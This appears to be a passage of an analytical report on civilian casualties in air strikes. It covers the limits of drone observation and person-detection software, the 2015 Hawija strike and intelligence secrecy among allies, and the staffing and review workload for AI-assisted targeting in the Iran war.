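The casualty shares add up to more than 100% because one strike can have several causes. The site percentages are consistent with 13 and 6 cases out of 35, so they are rough. A few very deadly strikes could dominate the casualty figures, and reporters could not sample sites at random from all strikes. But the military's figures are probably too low, since its reviewers relied mainly on overhead video, the same kind of evidence that had failed to show the civilians.

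Some checks for civilians lasted only 11 seconds, partly because drones were scarce. In June 2016 a strike on a motorcyclist in Mosul killed five civilians, including a man under a fruit stand's tarpaulin and another under the awning of an ice-cream shop. In Ramadi, a crew reported someone dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Analysts who later watched the video on a 62-inch screen concluded that the object was a child.

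In more than half of the credible cases, someone entered the area between the weapon's release and its impact. This was the most common problem but not the deadliest. Usually only one or two people entered, so these deaths made up 10% of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged.

At Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, a special operations team identified three "staging areas" in July 2016 and saw no civilians there. It expected to kill 85 fighters. According to survivors, about 200 villagers had spent every night for a month in four houses at the edge of the hamlet, as far as possible from the fighting. Khan documented more than 120 civilian deaths. The military's investigation concluded that 7 to 24 civilians might have died among the fighters.

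A spokesman for US Central Command told the newspaper that the enemy lived among civilians and often used them as shields. That makes civilians harder to distinguish from fighters, but it is also a reason to expect civilians at a target even before anyone looks for them.

### What "no civilians observed" is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody sleeps at a garage like this one. If people are there, a drone pass will miss all of them 60% of the time. If nobody is there, the crew will correctly see nobody. After one pass on which the crew sees nobody:

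chance of civilians = (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 20%

The pass lowers the chance that people are inside only from 30% to 20%. If a target list contained 100 such garages, each marked "no civilians observed", about 20 would have people inside, whereas "no civilians present" would mean that none did.

The answer depends on the kind of place as well as the quality of the sensors:

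| Place, with the chance of civilians beforehand | After seeing nobody, if the sensors miss everyone 60% of the time | After seeing nobody, if they miss everyone 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Remote ammunition bunker, 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Garage, 30% | 20% | 4% |
| House at night, 95% | 92% | 66% |

Even when the better sensors detect no one in a house at night, there is still a 66% chance that people are inside. Estimating the chance before considering the sensor results requires knowledge of how people live, and Khan found that planners sometimes got this wrong. They took residents leaving their homes at the sound of aircraft as evidence that the area was empty, but neighbours often gathered in one house for safety. Before a strike on a Mosul hospital in February 2017, analysts saw children in still images of the site and decided that attacking at night would ease the concern. The strike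 killed four civilians.

The 60% is the chance of missing everyone, not the chance of missing any one person. A detector's recall is the share of people present that it finds. If a detector with 50% recall detected each person independently, it would miss all of a group of ten once in 1,024 times. But if the ten are asleep under one roof, it will probably miss them all. This may be why undetected civilians were a factor in 37% of the cases at the visited sites but accounted for nearly three-quarters of the casualties.

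### Looking again from the same angle

A second drone pass helps less than it seems to. Suppose that when people are at the garage, they are all under the roof half of the time, where no pass will find them, and all outside the other half, where each pass has a 20% chance of missing them. One pass then misses everyone with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, as before. Two passes miss everyone with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.52, and more passes cannot bring this below 0.50.

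| Passes on which the crew saw nobody | Chance of civilians if every pass had a fresh 60% chance of missing them | Chance of civilians if the roof blocks every pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |

A neighbour might help more. Suppose a neighbour would know of about 70% of the people who sleep at garages, whether or not a drone could see them. If the neighbour knows of nobody at this one, the chance that someone is there falls from 18% after two passes to about 6%.

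Changing the angle can also work if the cover has gaps. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes earlier field tests of a drone that combined thermal images from many points along its path to remove the leaves from view. The drone found 38 of 42 people under forest canopy, with one false alert. It flew slowly at about 35 metres, and the people had to keep still and be warmer than their surroundings. An enemy might shoot down a drone flying that low, and a solid cover such as a garage roof has no gaps to see through.

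A drone's poor viewing angle contributed to deaths in East Mosul in January 2017. A first strike only partly collapsed a building where three families were sheltering, and the crew attacked it again. The military later found four adults and four children in imagery recorded between the two strikes, and noted that the angle had obscured them.

### How well current detectors find people

Most people in standard aerial image datasets are only 2 to 32 pixels in size, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field. Results from November 2026 vary widely with the light, the place and what the person is doing.

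| Test | People found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-rescue images in clear daylight | 75–89% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| The same images, darkened to resemble dim dusk | 0% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Real night images of city streets | 2 of 759 | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Mountain images from places new to the software | 45–54% | Venkat and Anjali |
| Thermal images from recordings new to the software | 55% | Venkat and Anjali |
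| One person keeping still in earth-coloured clothes, 60 to 117 metres below | 0–7.5% of samples | Venkat and Anjali |

Recall fell to zero in the darkened images for all three detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested, so choosing a different one of the three would not have solved the problem. Further training on less severely darkened images raised recall on the darkest ones to between 6% and 19%. But on the real night images, the retrained detector found only four people, up from two before retraining. Darkness may not fully explain that failure, because the detector had been trained on rescue scenes and the night images showed lit city streets.

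The still person in earth tones was hard to find even by a generous measure, which counted a success if the person was among the software's 16 best guesses. When the same person wore a bright vest, they were among those guesses in up to 100% of samples from 90 metres. The test involved one person at one site, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But a civilian asleep in a yard is more like the person in earth tones than the one in the vest.

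Published scores can also be too high because the test images resemble the training images. One small detector that Venkat and Anjali built found 33% of people when its training and test images came from the same recordings, and 12% when they came from different ones, though other differences between the two tests may have contributed. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023), Manzini and Murphy describe the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, who went missing in Japan. Dense trees limited the usual high-altitude views to open places such as riverbeds and trails. A detector with 84% recall on a standard benchmark produced no useful lead from 18,759 frames. It missed members of the search team and marked bushes and rocks as people.

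Software that finds vehicles well may still find people badly. *LiG-DETR* (2026) compares recent detectors on drone images by average precision, a score that combines recall, false alarms and how accurately the boxes fit the objects. The best model overall scored 64.4% for cars and 34.9% for pedestrians. After training only on cloudy scenes, it scored 23.6% for small objects in other cloudy scenes and 9.7% for small objects at night.

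None of these tests used a military system, which may have better cameras and more training data. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites the best-known figures for Maven, which are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has changed since then, and an overall rate for objects doesn't show how many people it missed.

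### Estimating recall

An army cannot work out recall by reviewing only what its software flagged. Suppose the software scans 10,000 drone images and marks people in 500 of them. Reviewers open all 500 and confirm 450, so 90% of the flags are correct. If the software missed people in another 50 images, it found 450 of 500, a recall of 90%. If it missed people in another 4,050, its recall is only 10%, but the reviewers' results would be the same.

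Reviewing the nominations that reached an approver can make the problem worse. If the software detects a family at a site, staff may drop the site or change the plan. The sites still marked "no civilians observed" are then a mix of empty sites and sites where the software missed everyone, without the sites where it detected people.

To estimate recall, the army needs a random sample of what the software did not flag. Suppose analysts search 400 of the 9,500 unmarked images and find people in 12, or 3%. That suggests about 285 missed images in total:

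recall = 450 ÷ (450 + 285) ≈ 61%

The sample contained only 12 misses, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 73%. The estimate also covers only people whom a careful analyst can see in an image. To count the people under roofs, the army would need to pick sites at random and find out by some other means who was there. The reporters' site visits in Iraq and Syria provided evidence from outside the video, but the sites were not a random sample, so the visits are better evidence that sensors missed people than of how often they did.

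Capture-recapture can help when no complete count exists. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose a drone identifies 40 occupied buildings in a town, and an aid group that has not seen the drone's results lists 50. Twenty buildings are on both lists. The drone found 20 of the aid group's 50, so its recall is about 40%, and the total is:

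occupied buildings = 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

The two lists together contain 70 different buildings, so about 30 are on neither.

This calculation works only if the lists are independent and people don't move between the two counts. Suppose another 100 buildings house displaced families who stay indoors and have never registered for aid. Neither list would include these buildings, so the calculation would still give a total of 100 when there were 200. The drone's true recall would be 20%.

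Planners calculated that a June 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in the industrial district of Hawija, Iraq, would kill no civilians. Displaced families had recently moved into abandoned houses in the district, and an old list of residents would not have included them. According to Khan, the explosion killed as many as 70 people, most of them from those families.

### Whether machines still see more

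Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues in *Sensing the Threat* that machines should search imagery first and leave judgement to people. Pierson says that no workforce can keep up with the volume of imagery, and that analysts treat software as advisory even when it outperforms them.

The ability to search every image is a strong argument for using software over large areas. Suppose analysts would find 80% of the people in the images they study but have time to study only 5% of the images. They would find 4% of all the people, while software with 50% recall that searches every image would find 50%.

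People are slow and make mistakes too. In *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024), online volunteers looked for a person in each of a series of drone images. They were less accurate when the person was farther away or more hidden. The experiment suggests that a human operator would need about 18 seconds to search 2,500 square metres, while software could do it in less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers knew that every image contained someone, so an analyst watching hours of mostly empty video might do worse.

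An approver has to decide about a single site. Software that can quickly search a whole province still cannot detect a mechanic under a garage roof. If it finds twice as many targets and each still has a 20% chance of undetected civilians, the army may carry out twice as many strikes on places with civilians inside.

Software can also detect something that people missed without identifying it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack blew off Barakat's right arm and killed his two companions. He told NPR that all three were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced it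 in late 2017. Harm there rose afterwards, but the timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase.

Running a person detector before a strike is worthwhile because one clear detection can stop the attack. If the detector finds nobody, the crew still needs to know how often it misses people under those conditions.

### What the screen would have to show

In the chat logs that Khan examined, crews recorded the men, women and children they had seen at a building as a "slant". For example, 4/1/3 meant four men, one woman and three children. A slant of 0/0/0 would look the same after 11 seconds of video as after a week of watching. For the garage, a more useful entry might be:

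| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People observed | None |
| Area covered | Yard and road, four minutes of video in total |
| Areas not seen | Inside the garage, under the rear awning, the caravan |
| Last look | 00:50, 24 hours before the planned strike |
| Chance of missing a person outdoors | Unknown for this camera at night |
| Other checks for residents | None |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting recall separately for conditions such as night, smoke and rain, at the confidence threshold the system will use in the field. They also point out that an aircraft can measure the light around it, so the display could warn a crew when it is too dark for the detector.

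The time of the last look matters even if the look was perfect. Suppose the look found the garage empty, and there is a 2% chance every hour that someone arrives and stays. If the strike comes 24 hours later, the chance that somebody is there is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. If it comes one hour later, the chance is 2%. People can still walk in during the last few seconds. In one Mosul strike, operators called off the attack twice because civilians came into view, then released a weapon that killed a man pushing a cart. A second drone with a wider view might have shown him approaching.

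## Approving on evidence that others withhold

A fuller entry for the garage would tell the commander where the drone crew had not looked, but it would not reveal evidence that others have collected and are not allowed to share, such as the call about the "long pipes". The call belongs to a compartment, so the commander may have to decide whether to attack based on a recording that only others in the same army are allowed to hear.

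### How secrecy rules divide people

One recording can carry several restrictions at once. The main ones in the American system are:

| Restriction | Whom it shuts out | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) | Anyone with a lower clearance | The government, after a background check that can take months |
| Compartment | Cleared people who are not on its list | The officials who keep the list |
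| Originator control | Anyone to whom a recipient wants to pass the information | The agency that produced it |
| "No foreign nationals" | Allied officers, whatever clearance they hold at home | The agency that produced it, within its government's disclosure rules |

The last rule can keep the evidence even from the allied pilot who will drop the bomb. Originator control is a particular problem for fused data because staff who want to use the call in a new product must first ask the agency that recorded it, and the agency may reply after the trucks have left.

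Agencies often get round these rules by sharing a sanitised extract, or "tearline", which gives the substance of a restricted report but leaves out whatever would identify its sources and methods. The name comes from a line on the page below which the text is safe to tear off and share. Tearlines were one way American intelligence reached Dutch officers before an air strike on Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, according to the official Dutch inquiry (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025).

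For the garage call, the extract might leave out the untested line and the machine translation and say only "Reporting indicates rockets at the garage." The commander may read that sentence but cannot judge from it how reliable the claim is.

### A restricted source inside a shared score

Suppose the army wants an ally to attack the garage. Under the points system described earlier, a site needs eight points, and the garage has ten, four of them from the call. Only the call is restricted, but a product normally takes the strictest marking of anything in it.

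| What the army shares | What the ally can work out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, so it must attack on request or decline |
| The total of ten and the three unrestricted items | A hidden source is worth four points |
| The total of ten alone | The garage qualifies, for unknown reasons |
| A new total of six, without the call | The garage does not qualify |

The second option gives the ally the most to check, but it also reveals that a secret source exists and how much the army values it. An enemy who obtained the list could do the same subtraction. The army therefore has a reason to hide the unrestricted items too and share only the total. A learned score such as 0.87 is even easier to release because nobody can work out from it how much the call contributed, but for the same reason the ally cannot question it.

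Extracts also make sources hard to count. Suppose two agencies each send the ally an extract in which an informant reports rockets. With the informants from the earlier example, the probability of rockets is about 50% if the two are independent and 9% if both agencies are using the same one. An ally who thinks the two cases equally likely should estimate 14%. This is much closer to 9% because two false reports are far more likely when the agencies share an informant than when they use separate ones. The agencies could resolve this by saying whether the extracts share a source, without naming anyone.

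### Why agencies withhold evidence

An Iraqi told the Sorgdrager commission how he had gathered information in Hawija while the Islamic State (ISIS) held the town. The local phone masts no longer worked, so he drove 15 minutes to get a signal from Kirkuk. ISIS killed one of his relatives after catching them making a call.

An extract that mentioned "a source who can see the warehouse gate" might have identified an informant like him. It would also have shown an approver that the source was in a position to know. This conflict is common, because the details that help an approver judge a source often help identify the source too. Secrecy also preserves surprise. If ISIS had learned that a warehouse holding car bombs was on a target list, it could have moved them out of it.

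These reasons justify hiding names, places and methods, but they are weaker grounds for hiding the date of the last observation or the fact that nobody has estimated how much explosive a building contains.

### What the Dutch could see before Hawija

Dutch F-16s joined the American-led coalition against ISIS in October 2014 and flew from Jordan. Most of the intelligence came from the Five Eyes, an alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The coalition's air headquarters in Qatar had one intelligence room for all partners, one for the Five Eyes and one for Americans alone.

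Each country could veto its own part in an attack through a "red card holder". The Dutch red card holder was formally the detachment commander in Jordan, who delegated the task to pilots in Qatar. They checked each proposed attack against the law of war and Dutch rules. If the official estimate predicted damage to buildings but no civilian deaths, they could accept the attack without consulting anyone.

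The Dutch representative at US Central Command told the commission that partners had agreed not to criticise or question one another's intelligence. He also recalled a rule requiring at least three separate sources before a site became a target. But an officer who could not ask about the sources had no way to tell whether they were separate. For Hawija, American planners relied on four reports, and the CIA had four human sources. American investigators withheld the origins of the four reports, so the commission could not check whether these sources overlapped.

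In practice the Americans relaxed the rules a little in early 2015, and Dutch officers could sometimes read over an American's shoulder. One red card holder said that Americans occasionally suggested he read something in a corner, and that he could sometimes judge their opinion of a target from their faces.

Because of the restrictions, the Netherlands also had fewer people in Qatar who might have asked questions. It left two planning posts there empty because whoever filled them would not have seen all the information, and it stationed its legal adviser in Jordan for a similar reason. The coalition partly lifted the restriction on legal advisers in February 2015, but the Dutch adviser reached Qatar only at the end of June, after the strike. No Dutch intelligence specialist was there to judge the evidence on targets.

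Denmark faced similar limits but sent a red card holder, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer from the start. A Danish air warfare expert told the commission that when Denmark refused a mission, it was usually because the intelligence officer thought the evidence was too poor. This account shows that a country outside the Five Eyes could challenge the evidence, though it comes from one person and doesn't show how often Denmark refused or whether it was right to do so.

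### The strike of 2 to 3 June 2015

The coalition located a group of warehouses in Hawija in December 2014 and concluded that ISIS was using them to build car bombs. American agencies had 13 sets of images from the period up to April 2015 and saw activity in only three of them. The commission could not establish how long anyone had watched the site for civilians. In July 2015, the papers for another car-bomb factory recorded 23 hours of video.

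The commission's account shows how unevenly the information was spread:

| Information | American agencies and planners | Dutch red card holders | Dutch pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors had detected home-made explosives about six times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The amount of explosives | No | No | No |
| The CIA's note about possible harm to an "adjacent residential neighbourhood" | Yes | No | No |
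| Where people lived nearby | Yes, in three neighbourhoods | In part | They knew the area was inhabited, but not where the homes were |

One red card holder believed there was no residential area within a few hundred metres, while the other remembered that people might walk home from a mosque through the industrial zone.

The first plan used five 500-pound bombs and carried a risk of civilian deaths. Planners then chose one 500-pound bomb and five smaller precision bombs. The new estimate was that a daytime attack would kill one civilian, the site's guard, and a night attack would kill none. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the smaller bombs, and the Americans were probably using theirs in Syria. The formal request reached the Dutch on 31 May, two days before the attack.

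The estimate of no deaths covered only the effects of the coalition's own bombs. American doctrine leaves secondary explosions out of the calculation because nobody can predict them consistently. The commander is supposed to consider them separately, using experience and judgement. The figure that allowed a red card holder to accept the attack on his own authority therefore left out the greatest danger at a bomb factory. Both holders said they had made no additional estimate of this risk. In 2020 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had made one, but the commission found no sign of it.

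The red card holders did improve the plan by getting the attack moved from 21:00 to just before midnight. They objected that people in Hawija would be outdoors at 21:00 to escape the heat. The American planner resisted at first, because a later attack meant rearranging a tanker aircraft, but then agreed. The holders could raise this objection without secret information because they only needed to know how people in Iraq spend summer evenings.

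Shortly after midnight, two F-16s released their bombs from 8 to 16 kilometres away. The largest bomb failed to explode. The first of the smaller ones set off an explosion that destroyed much of the industrial zone and damaged the surrounding neighbourhoods. The official Dutch figure is at least 70 civilian deaths. The peace organisation PAX, which interviewed more than 100 survivors with its partners, reports at least 85 in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

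### How far secrecy was to blame

The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) quotes the commission's main conclusion that the intelligence agencies had not noticed the large quantity of explosives. Secrecy was probably not the direct cause of the deaths, since the most important fact was missing from the American files too. Central Command told the commission that nothing had pointed to so large an explosion, and that Hawija was an outlier among decades of attacks on bomb factories. According to an Iraqi informant, a tanker lorry with unknown contents arrived about a day and a half before the strike, which even full access to the files on 31 May could not have revealed.

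But an officer who is used to extracts cannot tell withheld information from missing information. The Dutch saw about six detections of explosives with no quantities. The Americans might have left the amount out, or they might not have known it. An officer who was free to ask "How much?" could have learned that nobody knew, which was a good reason to be cautious about striking a bomb factory near homes.

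The CIA's note was secret, but the Dutch could have learned much about the neighbourhood without access to American files. The commission argued that a well-prepared detachment should have known that people live as well as work in the industrial zones of Iraqi towns. The International Organization for Migration had also reported that displaced people were arriving in Hawija. A local businessman told the commission that he had let some of them stay on his premises in the industrial zone.

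Secrecy continued to cause problems after the strike. In January 2016 the Dutch defence ministry received the American investigation with the CIA passage blacked out. The ministry first read that passage in a version the United States had released publicly under its freedom of information law. Some journalists and campaigners concluded that the Americans had deliberately kept a CIA warning from the Dutch. The commission disagreed, because such restrictions were normal in the coalition and the CIA had accepted the site as a legitimate target.

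### The Dutch response

The commission found that the Netherlands had relied entirely on American intelligence and had failed to build up its own. It also said the Dutch had knowingly taken a risk with their staffing in Qatar, and the right staff could have assessed the intelligence and the choice of weapons more carefully. It left legality to the courts, where survivors and relatives were suing the state.

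In March 2025 the Dutch cabinet apologised for the deaths and damage but maintained that the attack was lawful. It accepted that its staffing had created unnecessary risk, but noted that the commission had not concluded that better staffing would have changed the outcome. It also argued that a country the size of the Netherlands will always depend on its partners for some intelligence.

For future missions, the cabinet promised to replace the red card holder with an approval team that includes at least a legal and an intelligence expert. The red card holder could only block attacks, but the team must approve each one, so an attack can no longer go ahead just because nobody objected in time. Specialists in the Netherlands will help the team assess intelligence. If the Dutch cannot see enough of their partners' evidence, the cabinet will explain the risk to parliament before the mission. It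 also wants its usual partners to sign a letter of intent on what to settle before a joint operation, and has proposed that this include intelligence sharing.

None of this obliges the United States to show the Dutch more. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) predicts that countries outside the Five Eyes will remain dependent. It recommends that each at least have its own staff to verify intelligence and a legal adviser for whoever makes the national decision.

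Less than two weeks after the apology, the defence minister announced that staff had found F-16 video from the morning after the strike. The ministry had told the commission that the video no longer existed. *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Defence's February letter to parliament, reports that a separate inquiry found no sign of deliberate concealment. The Sorgdrager commission reopened its work and confirmed in January 2026 that the Dutch intelligence position in Iraq had been structurally inadequate. The minister apologised in person in Hawija the same month.

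### American restrictions during the Iran war

Secrecy can also keep information from people who serve the same country and already have clearances. In July 2026 Cohen reported for CNN that the Pentagon and Central Command were increasingly restricting basic information and planning details about the war with Iran, which the armed services had normally shared to coordinate operations. Cohen's anonymous sources said both were using classification powers usually reserved for highly sensitive information. One source had never seen those powers used "on stuff like this" and said that keeping the services separate stopped them from covering each other's weaknesses.

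A planner in another service who knows a site cannot object to an attack on it without hearing about the plan. Before the Minab strike, the analyst's note failed to reach the target staff because two systems were not connected, and deliberate restrictions on access can create the same kind of gap. There are legitimate reasons to limit access to war plans, since every extra reader is another possible leak, and the report doesn't link the new restrictions to any particular mistaken strike.

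### What could be done, and at what cost

| Remedy | What it might have changed at Hawija | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the approver | A red card holder reads the CIA's note | More people who could leak, and advisers with whom the approver may not discuss the evidence |
| Send a cleared proxy | An intelligence officer asks how much explosive the detections represent | Trained staff, and an approver who depends on the proxy |
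| Agree on minimum disclosure | The target papers say "quantity unknown" and "homes nearby" | Negotiation in advance, and more for an enemy to learn if the papers leak |
| Refuse when evidence is withheld | The Dutch decline, and the Americans wait, use other weapons or attack themselves | Delayed or lost attacks, and strained alliances |

Clearing approvers to see restricted intelligence does not give them the skill to judge it. The Dutch red card holders were pilots, who may not have known how to assess an intelligence file even if they could open it. A specialist proxy would therefore probably have been more useful at Hawija. Such a proxy can read the restricted report and tell the approver whether the evidence is strong, weak or incomplete without revealing the source. But the originating agency has to give the proxy access, and if it also chooses the proxy, the approver gains little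 independence from the agency.

Minimum disclosure needs no new clearances, and it can cover the facts that matter most to an approver and least to an enemy hunting for a source. For each target, the partners could agree to state:

- the date of the last observation
- whether any of the reports share a source
- any known risk to civilians
- which important facts nobody has established

An agency could still answer vaguely, but it would have to write "unknown" where an extract could simply leave the subject out.

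A country can use refusal as leverage when its partners need its help, as they did at Hawija, where the Dutch had the right bombs available. The Netherlands did turn down attacks during planning. It declined to bomb a chlorine gas plant because of the estimated civilian casualties, and it rejected another mission in May 2015 after extra video showed civilians near the target. The commission found no case in which a red card holder had stopped an attack already under way.

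A country that refused every target with withheld evidence would reject many sound ones, including those based on the best-placed and most carefully protected informants. Its partners might also take the targets to a country that asks fewer questions. Refusing only when the missing answer could change the decision would reduce both problems. At Hawija, the Dutch could have withheld approval until the Americans either estimated the amount of explosives or admitted that they could not. If the Americans could not, the Dutch would still have had to decide whether to approve the strike, but they would have known that it would hit an unknown quantity of explosives near people's homes.

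## Counting the hours that re-verification takes

Re-verifying the garage nomination would mean establishing its claims again from the underlying evidence, without relying on the 0.87. Little public information exists on how long this takes. The online volunteers who searched drone images needed about 18 seconds for every 2,500 square metres, so searching one image of everything within 200 metres of the garage would take about 15 minutes. The planning papers for a 2015 attack on a car-bomb factory in Iraq recorded 23 hours of video. At the other extreme, an Israeli source spoke of 20 seconds for each person Lavender had marked. The times below are assumptions, except for the search for people.

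| Job | What it involves for the garage | Minutes of work |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain recent imagery | Search the archives, or request a new picture | 10 |
| Compare it with older images | Look for new walls, gates, signs and vehicles | 20 |
| Search open sources | Look up the address, the business and its neighbours | 15 |
| Trace the intelligence reports | Find the recording of the call and ask the analyst about "rockets" | 30 |
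| Check identity | Compare the SIM and the handset, and look for evidence of who carries them | 20 |
| Assess civilian presence | Search one image for people (15 minutes), then ask who sleeps nearby (10 minutes) | 25 |
| Total | | 120 |

The table leaves out waiting time. A request for a new picture may take ten minutes to write and a day to fulfil, but the analyst can work on other nominations in the meantime. Waiting therefore doesn't increase the number of analysts an army needs, though they have to start earlier.

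### A thousand nominations a day

If each analyst has ten usable hours a day, the number of people needed is:

people = nominations per day × hours for each ÷ 10 = 1,000 × 2 ÷ 10 = 200

Ten people could give each nomination six minutes, less than the table allows for finding a recent image. One person could give each 36 seconds, enough to read the brief. The two-hour figure is uncertain, but even if each nomination took only half an hour, the work would still need 50 people.

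The 200 would also need the right skills. If one nomination in ten depended on a call in the dialect, and each call took half an hour to check, the army would need five people who spoke it, and extra imagery analysts could not replace them.

The United States attacked Iran at about this pace. Georgia Tech (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), that was reportedly ten times what US forces could process before they had Maven. In a sworn court declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a figure of 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* puts the total at 5,500 by 11 March, and Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

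| Period | Targets | Average per day | People needed at two hours each | Time for each if ten people shared the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 6 minutes |
| 96 hours during the war | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 12 minutes |
| 28 February to 11 March | 5,500 | 460 | 92 | 13 minutes |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 340 | 68 | 18 minutes |

Checking these targets could have taken more or less work than the counts suggest. Staff must also review nominations that they end up rejecting. But one set of images could cover several targets in the same compound, and analysts could have checked many of the first day's targets before the war. Nobody has published how many people checked the targets or how long they spent.

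Two hundred reviewers would be a small staff by the standards of earlier wars. The US Army corps that used Maven did with 20 people what had once taken about 2,000. It could have added 200 reviewers and still saved nearly nine-tenths of the staff. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes the need for checking as something of a paradox, because it can at first use up part of the time a new tool saves. An army that counts the whole saving is assuming that checking takes no time.

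### Cuts to the staff who looked for civilians

The Pentagon had begun to build a staff for some of this work. Its 2022 civilian-harm strategy called for mapping in real time where civilians were and analysing risks more deeply before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

The Pentagon set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023. Its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Two defence officials told Turse in July 2026 that the number was still nine. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Zhang (2026) reports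 in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's own team, which covered the Iran war, shrank from ten people to one.

At 25 minutes for each assessment of civilian presence, one person could cover 24 targets a day and ten people could cover 240. Even the full team could not have assessed all of the first day's targets that day. It could have assessed the 240 nearest to homes, or started beforehand and finished the whole list in a little over four days. One person would have needed about six weeks to finish the list.

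A former Pentagon official quoted in Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* said the strike on the Minab school may have resulted from such cuts. That is plausible, since the school was recognisable from the air, but a larger team might not have looked at that building. Wes Bryant, who was the centre's chief of civilian harm assessments until the cuts, told Turse that the centre now has little or no influence on operations. If so, restoring its staff would achieve little unless commanders also had to wait for its findings.

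### How the queue moves to review

Suppose staff once needed ten hours to prepare a nomination and two to check it, so checking took a sixth of the total time. If software cuts preparation to five minutes, checking takes 96% of the remaining time, and a commander who wants to go even faster has almost nothing else to cut.

Suppose an army has 20 reviewers, who together can check 100 nominations a day at two hours per nomination. Staff used to send the reviewers 80 nominations a day, but with new software they send 300. The backlog grows by 200 a day, and after five days it holds 1,000 nominations, or ten days' work.

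Delays start well before the reviewers reach full capacity, because nominations do not arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with a single reviewer who is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a check begins is:

wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × length of a check

If each check takes two hours, the wait is two hours when the reviewer is busy half the time, eight hours at 80% and 38 hours at 95%. A larger team has shorter waits at the same load, but its waits also rise steeply near capacity. An office where everyone is always busy will therefore miss many deadlines, even though it looks efficient.

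A target list has a closing time, so reviewers cannot let a backlog grow. The 20 reviewers have 200 hours a day between them, which allows 40 minutes per nomination if all 300 must get through. The alternative is to leave 200 off the list. Commanders and staff notice missing targets immediately, but the folder doesn't show that a reviewer skipped a comparison. When Pentagon leaders are pressing for more targets, as they reportedly were before the Iran war, reviewers have a strong incentive to skip the comparison.

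The errors that get through can rise much faster than the number of nominations. Suppose 3% of nominations are wrong, a two-hour check catches 90% of the errors, and a 40-minute check catches half:

before: 80 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.24 mistaken targets a day

after: 300 × 0.03 × 0.50 = 4.5 mistaken targets a day

The army has less than four times as many nominations and almost 19 times as many mistakes.

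The Iran campaign shows signs of such pressure. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, three people familiar with US vetting said that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. Another said the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts at Central Command. The military was also rushing in more analysts to vet targets as conditions changed, so it evidently saw the shortage.

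### What Congress heard and proposed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions. Two of the five represented organisations that campaign on the subject, but the concern applies however good the software is, because a person who has 36 seconds cannot establish where a claim came from, even if the claim is true.

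Most of the Senate's military AI bills rely on human judgement as the main safeguard. Just Security points out that the bills don't specify how much time, information and independence the human needs. A single officer approving a thousand targets a day could satisfy a law that requires human approval of every target.

A House bill introduced in July is more specific and would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If verification took 20 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would need 33 people. But people wrote the record that listed the Minab school as a naval facility, so a similarly old entry might count as the non-AI source. The requirement would be more useful if the non-AI source also had to be recent.

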